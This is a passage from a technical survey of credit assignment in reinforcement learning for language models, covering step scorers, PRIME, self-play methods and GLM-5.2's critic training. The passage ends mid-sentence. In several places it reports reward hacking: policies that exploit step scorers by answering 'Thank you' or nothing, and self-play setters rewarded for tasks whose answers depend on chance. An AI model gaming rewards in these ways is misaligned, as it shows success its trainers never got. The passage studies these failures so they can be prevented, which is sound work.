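In practice they multiply each step's score $r_i$ by a weight proportional to $e^{-r_i/T}$, with $T$ = 0.1, which gives nearly all the weight to the lowest-scoring step. They then sum the results as usual.

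If a correct step scores +1 and a wrong one −1, the steps of A-slip score +1, −1 and +1. The summed returns are +1, 0 and +1, which rewards the choice of A and does not penalise the slip. PURE's returns are −1, −1 and 0, and adding safe steps does not change them. The choice of A is still penalised for the slip, as it is with an outcome reward, but the restatement no longer is.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems. One run used step scores alone, one used a program that checks answers, and one used step scores on every problem plus checked answers on a tenth of them.

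| Reward | Average of five benchmarks | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5% | 47.5% |
| Checked answers | 48.3% | 60.0% |
| Step scores, minimum | 49.3% | 60.0% |
| Both, minimum | 53.3% | 82.5% |

With step scores, the model reached a given accuracy on MATH in about 30% of the training steps needed with checked answers. The advantage of the combined reward is less certain, because 4.5 of the 5 points by which it beats checked answers alone come from AMC 2023, a small competition set. On the other four benchmarks, the two runs differ by less than a point on average.

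The minimum also has a weakness, because the model can raise it by leaving out a risky step, though not by adding a safe one. In every run with step scores alone, the model eventually began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the scorer, which processes text from left to right and cannot detect that nothing follows a harmless opening. They regard the problem as inevitable with scorers of this type. Including the small share of checked answers prevented it.

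### Rewarding the change in a potential

Another way to remove the reward for padding is to give each step the change in some quantity $\Phi$, called a potential, that depends only on the current state:

$$r_t = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t), \qquad \sum_{k\ge t} r_k = \Phi(s_{\text{end}}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

When the changes in $\Phi$ are added up, the intermediate potentials cancel. A step that leaves $\Phi$ unchanged earns nothing, and a later step can cancel the reward for raising $\Phi$ by lowering it again. *Math-Shepherd* also defines the quality of a step as its potential to reach the right answer, but its PPO rewards each step for the level of this potential rather than the change in it. After A the level is 0.75, so under soft labels each further step that leaves it unchanged would earn another 0.75 rather than 0.

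If the potential $\Phi$ has the same value, say 0, for every finished answer, it cannot change which answers are best. With the outcome reward $R$ included, the return from step $t$ is $R - \Phi(s_t)$, so the potential acts as a baseline and does not change the expected gradient, even if $\Phi$ is a poor estimate of the value. This guarantee fails if each step is credited only with its own change in $\Phi$, because errors in $\Phi$ then bias the update, as a critic's errors do when $\lambda$ is 0. It also fails if the final potential varies for reasons other than the outcome, because training then also rewards the model for raising that potential.

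### DeepSeek's objections and PRIME

DeepSeek tried step scoring for R1 and listed it among its unsuccessful attempts, as Cheng and colleagues note. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, describe three obstacles and report that DeepSeek came to similar conclusions:

- Steps have no natural boundaries, and it is often unclear whether one is correct. A wrong attempt may help by ruling out an approach.
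- A fixed scorer invites the policy to exploit its errors, but updating it during training requires new step labels all the time.
- Training a separate scorer adds the cost of collecting data and another stage of training.

PRIME, the method they propose, gets token rewards from a scorer that has seen only final outcomes. The scorer is a language model $\pi_\phi$, and the reward for a token is

$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)},$$

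where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model and $\beta$ is 0.05. The sum of these rewards over an answer is the scorer's estimate of the log-odds that the answer is right. After each batch, PRIME compares that estimate with the checked outcome and updates $\pi_\phi$ with the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions. The scorer starts as a copy of the policy, so PRIME needs no step labels, no step boundaries and no separate training stage.

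The log-ratio of a whole prefix is a potential, and the token reward is the change in it. Its meaning is easiest to see at the start of training, when the policy and the reference are the same model. For a single question, the scorer's loss is then lowest when $\pi_\phi$ equals the policy conditioned on success, the distribution that imitation of right answers also aims at. The reward becomes

$$r_\phi = \beta\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{V(s_t)}.$$

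The reward is 0.05 × ln 1.5 ≈ +0.020 for choosing A, −0.035 for choosing B and 0 for restating a right answer, while the slip has an unlimited penalty. A perfect scorer would therefore measure whether a step improved the chance of success, but a real one makes only small updates and must generalise from other questions.

PRIME combines these rewards with the leave-one-out advantage of the checked outcome $R_i$:

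$$\widehat{\mathrm{Adv}}_{i,t} = \sum_{s\ge t}\gamma^{s-t}\big(r_\phi(y_{i,s}) - \bar r_{-i}\big) + R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j,$$

where $K$ is the number of answers to the question, $\gamma$ is a discount factor and $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average process reward of the other answers. Subtracting an average at every token partly spoils the cancellation. A neutral token contributes $-\bar r_{-i}$ instead of 0, which favours long answers if the average is negative and short ones if it is positive. Cheng and colleagues ran into a related problem when they subtracted a baseline once per step, and their model learned to write its whole answer as a single step.

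Cui and colleagues first gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a short stage of supervised training, then trained it with reinforcement learning, sampling four answers per question. The average in the table covers five mathematics and two programming benchmarks.

| Method | Training steps | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0 | 3.3% | 66.2% | 28.8% |
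| RLOO, outcomes only | 240 | 20.0% | 73.2% | 36.9% |
| PRIME | 240 | 20.0% | 78.2% | 41.0% |
| PRIME | 592 | 26.7% | 79.2% | 43.9% |

PRIME reached the same training reward with 2.5 times fewer samples. A scorer trained in advance on extra answers and then frozen did worse than one that kept being updated. The gain in sample efficiency may not come from better credit for individual tokens, because the scorer also adds a second score for each whole answer.

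The log-ratio reward comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which found that adding step labels to the outcome labels did not improve results further. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) trains the same kind of scorer on pairs of better and worse runs. The 2025 paper overstates PRIME's limits in saying that it only works with outcomes of 0 or 1, since PRIME's reward for programs is the fraction of tests passed.

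### Step credit from a known answer

Work from 2026 often avoids a trained scorer by using the reference answer that the checker already has. *GRPO-VPS* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) splits each answer into segments and, after each one, measures the probability $C_k$ that the model would give the correct answer $y^*$ if it had to answer at once. It adds the change to GRPO's credit, without the division by the standard deviation:

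$$\widehat{\mathrm{Adv}}_{i,k} = R_i - \mathrm{mean}(\mathbf R) + \alpha\,(C_k - C_{k-1}), \qquad C_k = \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x, z_{\le k}).$$

Here $z_{\le k}$ is the text up to the end of segment $k$, $\mathbf R$ is the group's set of rewards, and $\alpha$ is 1.2. The calculation requires only one pass over the finished text and no continuations.

$C_k$ measures whether the model is ready to answer, not its chance of succeeding after more work. Suppose the model in the running example can't guess the answer before doing the working. Choosing A then leaves $C$ near 0 and gets no extra credit. The correct working raises $C$ to 1 and gets 0.5 + 1.2 = +1.7. The slip leaves $C$ at 0, so all three steps of A-slip still receive −0.5, as under uniform credit. The method can reward the step that produces the answer, but it tends to miss the earlier choice that made the answer likely.

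On four mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 41.0% with GRPO to 43.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 51.2% to 52.3% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The two models' answers were 11% and 14% shorter, though the average lengths in the results exceed the 3,072-token limit the paper gives for its tests. The smaller model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 18.3% to 15.0%. GRPO with a conventional trained step scorer reached 40.7% and 52.0%, so the advantage over it is clear only for the smaller model.

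Step credit can measure something more definite when a model searches, because a query either finds useful documents or does not. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the potential as the average log-probability per token of the reference answer, given only the question and the documents found so far. It excludes the model's own reasoning so that the model cannot raise the potential by hinting at an answer. The credit for a search is the final potential minus the potential just before the search. Training normalises this credit against other runs of the same task and adds a tenth of it to the usual advantage. A search that finds no new document cannot receive positive credit.

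They also tested clipping each change before adding the changes together. Suppose one search raises the potential from −8 to −4, a second lowers it to −7, and a third leaves it unchanged. The total change is +1. Clipping each change to between −2 and 2 gives +2 − 2 + 0 = 0, so the second search cancels the credit for the useful first one. Clipping can also produce a positive total when the potential ends where it started. Two gains of 2 followed by a loss of 4 sum to 0, but the loss is clipped to −2, which makes the total +2.

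Across seven question-answering benchmarks, the unclipped version gave exactly matching answers 38.2% of the time with a 3-billion-parameter model and 42.6% with a 7-billion-parameter one, which is 1.03 and 4.80 points above GRPO. The larger gain is partly due to GRPO's weak result with the larger model, which was only 0.6 points better than with the smaller one. RLOO, a similar method, reached 40.6% with the larger model. Where the trainer placed credit mattered as much as how much it gave. In the clipped version, crediting the query without the reasoning that led to it lowered the smaller model's score from 38.1% to 35.3%, below GRPO.

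*Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) checks separately whether a run found the evidence and whether it answered correctly. If the search found the evidence but the answer is wrong, the answer is penalized more than the search. A right answer that doesn't use the available evidence gets less credit. These adjustments change a token's advantage by at most 10%. The method raised average accuracy over Search-R1, an earlier search agent trained on outcomes, by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 6.3 points for a 30-billion-parameter one.

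Some recent methods still use a scorer and have the old problem with safe steps. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing yes-or-no model to judge whether each step of an agent's run made progress, and credits the step with the model's normalised answer. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, this raised GRPO's success rate from 66.3% to 90.0% on simulated housework and from 59.1% to 72.2% on a simulated shopping site. This credit is not the change in a potential, and on the shopping site it would have taught the agent to browse and not buy. An untrained agent there searches sensibly but buys the wrong products, so searching scored above average and buying below it. Fan and colleagues noticed this before training and fixed it by comparing each action only with others of the same kind, which requires someone to define the kinds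 for each new task.

### Whether outcome data are statistically weaker

All these methods assume that step scores provide useful information that scores for whole answers lack. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under standard assumptions about data coverage, learning from only the total score of each answer increases the number of samples needed by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps, compared with learning from step scores.

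Coverage means that the data contain a good policy's choices often enough to learn from them. Suppose a task has 20 separate decisions with two options each, and the data come from random choices. Each good decision appears in half of the runs, but all 20 appear together in only about one run in a million. The theorem shows that covering the individual decisions is enough to learn from outcome data, so the data need not contain a complete good run. For example, if each decision adds its own amount to the total reward, ordinary regression can recover the 20 amounts from a modest number of totals.

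The result is less reassuring for language models. Coverage assumptions usually concern state-action pairs, and in text generation the state is everything written so far. Covering the states near the end of an answer therefore requires covering nearly complete answers, the demanding condition that the theorem was meant to avoid. The theorem is also about the number of samples rather than the amount of computation, and a polynomial factor can be very large for answers of 10,000 tokens.

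A second result, proved by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, is that the advantage function of any policy, even a poor one, can serve as an optimal process reward when the learner has a checker or can sample continuations. For text generation, this follows from the telescoping sum. The advantages of any fixed policy add up to $R - V(s_0)$ along every answer, including answers that the policy would rarely write, so maximising their sum is the same as maximising the outcome. Jia et al. conclude that any practical gap between step and outcome supervision probably comes from the algorithms and not from a lack of information in the outcomes.

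## Self-play in SPIRAL and Absolute Zero

The methods so far train on a fixed collection of questions. In self-play, the model also produces the opponents, tasks or rival answers that it learns from, so the credit for one piece of text depends on text the same model wrote in another role. Researchers use the name for three different arrangements. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (SPIN; Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to prefer answers from a dataset to answers from an earlier version of itself. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has one model play both sides of a game. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has one model set tasks and then solve them.

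### Preferring dataset answers in SPIN

SPIN works in rounds. At the start of a round, a frozen copy of the model, $\pi_t$, answers every prompt $x$ in a dataset of example answers. Each prompt then has a dataset answer $y$ and a model answer $y'$, and training lowers the loss

$$L_{\text{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+e^{-m})\big], \qquad m = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}.$$

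The margin $m$ is positive when training has raised the probability of the dataset answer by a larger factor than the probability of the model's own answer. Both ratios cover whole answers, so the loss gives every token of $y$ the weight $+\beta\sigma(-m)$ and every token of $y'$ the weight $-\beta\sigma(-m)$. Each round begins with $m = 0$, so the weights start at $\pm\beta/2$ and shrink in magnitude as training increases $m$.

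The loss does not depend on whether an answer is right. If the dataset answer to the three-step problem is A-right and the model writes another A-right answer in different words, SPIN penalizes the model's answer as much as it would penalize B-slip. At the start of a round, these penalties average to zero for the same reason that a baseline term does, so the expected first update is ordinary imitation of the dataset. The penalties affect the expected update only once the model has moved away from the copy.

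Chen and colleagues prove that the process stops when the model's answers follow the same distribution as the dataset, and they acknowledge that this limits what a model can learn from SPIN. They ran four rounds on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on the same data, using 50,000 of its prompts. The average over six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, with gains of 2.66 points in the first round and 1.32 in the second. Further epochs of ordinary fine-tuning added less than a point. They describe the target answers as human, but the dialogues in this experiment came from OpenAI's models, so the quality of those models' writing set the limit.

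### One model on both sides of a game

Instead of using a dataset, SPIRAL trains a model by having it play two-player games against itself, with a prompt that tells it which side it is on. At each turn, the model writes out its reasoning and then a move. The games are zero-sum, so the winner receives +1 and the loser −1 at the end, and a draw gives both 0. Earlier turns receive no reward. The model trains on tic-tac-toe, a small poker game called Kuhn poker, and a simple negotiation game.

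Every token in every turn that a player took receives the same advantage, which is the player's result minus a baseline for that game $G$ and role $p$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Adv}}_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}, \qquad b_{G,p} \leftarrow 0.95\,b_{G,p} + 0.05\,R_p.$$

The baseline is a running average of past results. (The published algorithm updates it before subtracting it, which only multiplies every advantage by 0.95.) A separate baseline for each player is useful because many games favour one side. If the first player wins 60% of games and there are no draws, the baselines settle at 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 for the first player and −0.2 for the second.

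| Outcome | Share of games | Credit for the first player's turns | Credit for the second player's turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player wins | 60% | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Second player wins | 40% | −1.2 | +1.2 |

A win in the weaker role earns more credit than a win in the stronger role, and the average credit for each role is zero. A single baseline for both roles would have no effect, because the two players' results always sum to zero and the baseline would therefore be zero.

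All of a player's turns still get the same credit, so a win rewards blunders along with good moves. The result also depends on the opponent's moves, which add noise but no bias, like the lottery draw in Pan and Schölkopf's example. The cards in Kuhn poker add more noise, and a baseline that depends only on the game and the role cannot remove it.

### The ablation and the transfer to mathematics

Liu and colleagues compared SPIRAL with plain REINFORCE, which lacks role baselines. Without them, the model stopped reasoning before its moves. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its accuracy on mathematics fell from 35% to 12%. The collapse came between 100 and 200 training steps, depending on the measurement. With role baselines, responses stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters, and accuracy on general reasoning benchmarks rose from 40% to 47%.

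Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy gradients. But in the 60/40 example, the role baselines reduce the mean squared weight on a turn only from 1 to 0.96, so noise can't be the whole explanation unless one of the games was far more lopsided. The baselines may also have helped because of clipping. SPIRAL passes over each batch twice and clips the probability ratios, and Han and Hu's result implies that a baseline can then change the expected update as well as its noise.

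Training on the games also made the models better at mathematics, although it included no mathematics problems. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks. The imitation column gives results for models fine-tuned on 25,000 winning game records from Qwen3-32B, a larger model.

| Model | Before | Imitating game records | SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 32.4% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
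| Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.1% | 44.8% | 48.5% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.6% | 25.3% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.6% | 20.2% | 20.7% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.0% | 61.1% | 64.4% |

The gains are large for the three base models but only one or two points for the two models that already had instruction or reasoning training. This suggests that much of the benefit is a general habit of reasoning to the end and stating an answer, which a base model can pick up from almost any task with a checkable result. Liu and colleagues argue more specifically that games teach reasoning patterns that transfer to mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 classify the reasoning in games and in mathematics solutions, and late in training it found case-by-case analysis in 72% of the game reasoning and 71% of the mathematics solutions. Those figures do not show that the games caused the pattern in mathematics.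 The main comparisons are with imitation and with fixed opponents, so they do not settle whether games teach mathematics as well as mathematics problems would.

The comparison with fixed opponents illustrates why self-play supplies a useful signal. A model training against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite won none of its games at step 16. When a model always loses, its baseline falls to −1 and every advantage becomes zero, as in a GRPO group whose answers are all wrong. By step 384 the model was winning 62.5% of its games. The self-play model's results stayed close to even throughout, with wins in 50.9% to 52.3% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier.

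### Setting tasks and solving them

Absolute Zero builds its tasks from short Python programs. Each task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, with one part hidden. In deduction tasks the solver predicts the output, in abduction tasks it finds an input that gives the stated output, and in induction tasks it writes a program that fits several input-output pairs. The same model that solves the tasks also proposes them, using a different prompt that shows it some of its past tasks and asks for a different one. A Python interpreter runs each proposed program to get the true output and later checks the solver's answer.

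The solver earns 1 for a right answer. To score the setter, the trainer has the solver attempt the task $n$ times and measures the share of right answers, $\hat p$. The setter's reward is

$$r_{\text{set}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat p = 0 \text{ or } \hat p = 1\\ 1-\hat p & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The formula gives its highest reward to a task that the solver gets right exactly once, although Zhao and colleagues say that it favours tasks of moderate difficulty. The average reward favours somewhat easier tasks, because the solver often fails every attempt at a very hard task, which then gets no reward. If the true pass rate is $p$ and the solver makes $n$ attempts, the average reward is $1 - p - (1-p)^n$. This peaks at a pass rate of about 0.26 with eight attempts and about 0.17 with 16, so measuring the pass rate more precisely with more attempts pushes the setter towards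 harder tasks.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, aim for the middle instead. They train two separate copies of a model, one to write mathematics questions and one to answer them, with no program to supply the answers. The most common answer among the solver's attempts serves as the label, and $\hat p$ is the share of attempts that agree with it. Before a deduction for repetition, the setter earns

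$$r_{\text{set}} = 1 - 2\,\big|\hat p - \tfrac12\big|.$$

With eight attempts at a task, the two rewards compare as follows.

| Attempts that count as right | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | cannot occur |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero's choice fits the earlier finding that group-relative methods make their largest update when half the sampled answers to a question are correct. Absolute Zero rewards its setter most for tasks so hard that many groups of answers would contain no correct one.

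### How credit reaches the setter

Suppose a setter wrote the three-step problem and two of the solver's four answers are right. Absolute Zero's formula gives the setter a reward of 0.5, while R-Zero's gives it 1 if the two wrong answers differ. The reward is then used like any other outcome reward. With Absolute Zero's 0.5, if the setter's recent rewards average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, every token of the task receives (0.5 − 0.4)/0.2 = +0.5, and the solver's mistakes affect the setter's training only through this one number.

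In Absolute Zero, the setter and solver share parameters, so the setter's reward also depends on those parameters through the solver's performance. Differentiating the reward through the solver would train the model to get worse at its own tasks. The update avoids this by treating the setter's reward as a constant.

Absolute Zero keeps a separate baseline for each of the six combinations of task type and role, and divides by that combination's standard deviation. Typical rewards differ between setting and solving, and among the three task types, so a pooled baseline would credit the model for being in the role with higher typical rewards. The six baselines don't account for the difficulty of individual tasks. If the solver gets 70% of deduction tasks right, a right answer receives about +0.65 whether the task was easy or nearly impossible. GRPO's group baseline would give a right answer +0.33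 on a task with a pass rate of 0.9 and +3 on one with a pass rate of 0.1.

### Results against fixed problems

Zhao and colleagues compared their models with published models that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on fixed problem sets. The table shows averages of coding and mathematics scores, and its third column gives the score of the best published model trained from the same starting model.

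| Starting model | Before | Fixed problems | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 44.3 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 20.5 | 19.2 |

Absolute Zero claims to beat models trained on human-written problems because it scored 50.4. That claim depends on starting from the Coder model, where the best rival had trained on 22,000 coding problems and no mathematics. Absolute Zero scored 61.6 on coding and the rival scored 60.0, so the gap comes almost entirely from mathematics. When training started from the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, Open-Reasoner-Zero did better with 57,000 fixed problems. The training runs also differ in more than their source of tasks, so the table supports the view that self-set tasks can come close to human-written ones, but it doesn't show that they are better.

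R-Zero's results are similar, with a smaller gap between the two methods. On Qwen3-4B-Base, it reached an average of 49.07 on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.99 for GRPO on human-labelled problems. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the figures were 53.62 and 53.15. In another set of results in the same paper, the smaller model did slightly better with the human-labelled problems. Training on the labelled problems after R-Zero worked best, bringing the two models to 51.34 and 56.84 at their best checkpoints.

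Rewarding the setter seems to contribute only part of these gains. When Zhao and colleagues prompted the setter for tasks but trained only the solver, the average fell from 46.8 to 45.4. In R-Zero's main results, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 52.10 with questions from an untrained setter and 53.72 with questions from a trained one. The difference was larger for the 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 45.01 with the untrained setter and 49.93 with the trained one. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) trains only the solver.

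### Invalid tasks

A setter that gets more reward when the solver fails can be rewarded for tasks with no proper answer. If a program printed the result of a coin flip, a solver would be right about half the time, so the task would look well chosen. Absolute Zero therefore runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ. A coin-flip program would still pass this check half the time, but the setter also loses reward for every proposal the checks reject.

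Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested what happens without such a check. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on output prediction in an Absolute Zero-style loop, starting from an accuracy of about 0.14. The solver's reward depended either on whether its answer matched the true output or on the share of 16 attempts that agreed with it. With the check, accuracy reached 0.71 when both roles were rewarded using true outputs and 0.67 when the solver was rewarded for agreement. Without it, accuracy fell below 0.01 under every combination of rewards they tried.

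The collapse happened in two ways. Solvers rewarded for agreement converged on the same wrong answers, both in Python and in a small artificial language where every program has exactly one output. Solvers rewarded for true outputs failed only in Python, where the setter filled the training pool with programs whose output depended on details such as hash ordering or how decimals are displayed. In the artificial language, they stayed near their starting accuracy.

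Pu and colleagues also admitted a fraction of the failed programs. Test accuracy barely changed when they admitted 5%, was still 0.651 at 20%, and fell to 0.004 at 40%. But at 5%, the gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy during training had already widened from 0.16 to 0.44, so test accuracy can stay high while a loop is starting to fail.

They conclude that filtering tasks matters more than designing rewards. That is too broad for the evidence, because their setter's reward was one minus the pass rate, even when the pass rate was zero. A task that was never solved therefore received the maximum reward of 1, whereas Absolute Zero gives it a reward of 0. Their experiments show that these particular rewards need a filter, but they don't show how well Absolute Zero's reward would work without one.

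### Wrong labels

R-Zero's setter has a different problem, because its reward is highest when the solver's vote is close, and a close vote is weak evidence that the majority answer is correct. Suppose the solver answers a question ten times, and five answers give the same wrong value, three are right and two give other wrong values. The setter gets the full reward of 1, and the question passes R-Zero's filter, which keeps questions with three to seven agreeing answers. If the solver's training group splits the same way, GRPO gives +1 to the five wrong answers and −1 to the three right ones. An ambiguous question with two reasonable readings would also earn the setter the full reward.

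Huang and colleagues checked the labels against GPT-4o's answers and found that accuracy fell from 79% to 69% and then 63% over three rounds, as the questions became harder. The labels were still better than the solver's individual answers, which agreed with GPT-4o on 50.5% of the last set, so training on them could help. But the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average dropped from 49.07 to 46.52 in the next round, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) found a similar fall with human-verified answers, from 83% to 65% over five rounds. When training also used a memory of the solver's past errors, accuracy on the last round's questions was 72%. The full method's mathematics score peaked later and higher, at 72.3% in round 5 compared with 69.5% in round 3, but then declined too.

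A program can run correctly and still give the wrong answer if it misinterprets the task. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read "at most n" as "less than n", then had it write task descriptions and programs to compute the answers. The programs contained the same misreading, so the answer key did too. After three rounds of training to imitate its own solutions that matched the key, the model gave the true answer at most 3% of the time on questions where the two readings differ. When the unaltered model wrote the programs for the answer key, this rose to 23–58%.

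Absolute Zero's deduction tasks avoid this problem because they show the solver the program itself. In the same study, answer keys from running the displayed code corrected most of the model's natural mistakes about how Python rounds and divides. But a correct key is not enough if the model is consistently wrong, because eight attempts at a task will then seldom include a right answer. Chauhan and colleagues' loop discards tasks that no attempt solves, and Absolute Zero gives the setter no reward for them. The setter therefore has the least incentive to write the tasks that could correct the model's consistent errors.

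### Loss of variety

A setter can also keep earning reward by repeating one kind of task. To discourage this, R-Zero groups questions with similar wording and deducts from each question's reward the fraction of the batch that its group fills, so a question whose group fills a fifth of the batch loses 0.2. Without this penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average was 45.76 instead of 49.07. Absolute Zero includes past tasks in the setter's prompt. Removing them lowered the overall average from 46.8 to 43.8, a larger drop than leaving the setter untrained caused.

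Penalties on shared wording miss reworded problems, and penalties applied within one batch miss repeats from earlier batches. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls the result a "Diversity Illusion". It keeps a memory of old questions and expresses questions as code to compare the skills that old and new ones require. This works less well for subjects that are hard to express as code. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds disagreement between several solvers to the setter's reward. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) puts a few human-written examples in the setter's prompt and mixes human problems into training.

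Variety can run out even when every task is valid. In the stable runs of Pu and colleagues, fewer than 1% of the setter's proposals eventually entered the training pool, and learning stalled once the solver had used up the stored tasks. No reward can fix this if the setter never writes the missing tasks. Chauhan and colleagues asked their altered model for lists that did not contain the limit n. None of the 2,061 tasks they could check had such a list, compared with 27% of the checkable tasks from the unaltered model. The examples they had used to plant the misreading had no such lists either, and prompting did not overcome that gap.

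## Why GLM-5.2 went back to a critic for long tasks

Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, used to train them with GRPO. In June 2026 it released GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, trained with PPO and a learned critic. The company's announcement, *GLM-5.2* (2026), presents it as a model for long tasks such as large software projects, with a context window of a million tokens. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the runs were so long that the team divided each one into pieces. This made it hard to average over a group, so the team switched to a critic that judges each attempt individually.

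### Cutting a run into segments

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) developed this division at Tsinghua University and describe it in *CompactionRL*. Z.ai used it to train GLM-5.2. In each turn, an agent writes a response, usually with a tool call, and then reads the tool's output. All of this text accumulates in its context window. When fewer than 10,240 tokens of space remain, the model summarizes its work so far, then continues from the summary and its last two turns, without the rest of the history. The experiments use windows of 64,000 or 80,000 tokens and allow up to three of these compactions, so a run consists of one to four stretches of work.

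Training also has to assign credit to the model's summaries, because the model can't use anything they leave out. When Li and colleagues changed only the model that wrote the summaries, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. CompactionRL trains summaries and ordinary work on the same final reward. *RECAP* (2026) argues that this reward is a noisy signal for a single compaction, because the compaction's effect depends on many later actions. It adds a second signal that evaluates each compaction directly.

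GRPO can still be used when a run is split into segments. The reward belongs to the whole run, so a trainer can average it over several runs of the same task and give every segment the difference between its run's reward and that average. Li and colleagues note that two earlier systems, SUPO and Memex(RL), train with GRPO on split runs. However, the group average ignores the state from which each segment starts. One segment may begin with a good summary of a nearly finished job and another with a summary that omits the crucial error message. Their chances of success differ, but the group average gives them the same baseline, whereas a critic can predict a different value from each summary.

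Averaging the loss over segments would also give more weight to runs with more segments. Agent Lightning had the same problem with its samples. CompactionRL instead weights every token equally, as DAPO does, and this fix works with or without a critic.

### Waiting for the slowest run

GRPO can't compute any advantage until every run in the group has finished. This matters little when all answers take a minute, but agent runs vary widely in length, and compaction adds to the variation. If running times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour, the slowest of eight runs takes 2.7 hours on average, so the average run waits 1.7 hours after it finishes before the trainer can use it.

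In asynchronous training, some machines generate runs while others update the model, so neither has to stop for the other. The model keeps changing while a finished run waits for the rest of its group to finish, so the run becomes more off-policy. A critic removes this wait because it provides a baseline for each run as soon as it ends.

*SeeUPO* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason for caution about group-relative advantages. It proves that they lead to the best policy when combined with plain REINFORCE and no discounting. With PPO-style updates, which reuse slightly old data, each update is guaranteed to improve the policy only if the whole task is a single action. However, PPO's own guarantee assumes accurate advantages, which a learned critic may not provide.

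### The 2025 repairs to PPO

Critics had worked poorly on long answers before. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) attributes PPO's failures on long reasoning to a badly initialised critic and a final reward that fades before it reaches the early tokens. Its method, VC-PPO, makes one change to address each problem.

The first change is to train the critic before the policy. The trainer samples answers from the initial policy and fits the critic to their results, so that the critic's predictions match that policy before they affect any update. Otherwise, the first updates could make the policy stop reasoning at length. In the paper's ablations, this pretraining was crucial.

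The second change is to use separate values of $\lambda$ for the policy and the critic in generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the formula that blends the critic's predictions with the observed reward. With $\lambda$ = 1, the critic's training target is the actual result at every position. With $\lambda$ = 0.95, the target for an early token comes almost entirely from the critic's own predictions for the next hundred tokens or so, and a correction at the end of a long answer takes many rounds of training to reach the early tokens. A lower $\lambda$ may still help the policy, because it reduces noise.

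VAPO, another method from 2025, sets the policy's $\lambda$ according to the length $l$ of the answer. In the form that GLM-5.2's developers adopted,

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{1.5\,l}.$$

The weight of the final reward at the first token is then about $e^{-2/3} \approx 0.51$ for answers of any length. The two rules compare as follows for a 10,000-token answer.

| Distance from the final token | Weight with $\lambda$ = 0.95 | Weight with $\lambda$ set by length |
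|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.6% | 99% |
| 1,000 tokens | practically 0 | 94% |
| 5,000 tokens | practically 0 | 72% |
| 10,000 tokens | practically 0 | 51% |

Suppose the answer in the three-step example is this long, the result becomes clear 5,000 tokens after the choice of method, and the critic's estimates for A and B are the same until then. The average credit for choosing A is 0.72 × 0.25 = +0.18 with the length-based rule and practically zero with $\lambda$ = 0.95. But the length-based rule also makes this credit noisier than $\lambda$ = 0.95 does. Even with a perfect critic, later events would make it vary with a standard deviation of 0.31, compared with 0.43 under uniform credit.

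Compaction complicates this calculation, because CompactionRL processes each segment separately and places the final reward at the end of every one. The opening segment would then look as if it led straight to the result. Li and colleagues correct for this by shrinking the advantages in segment $s$:

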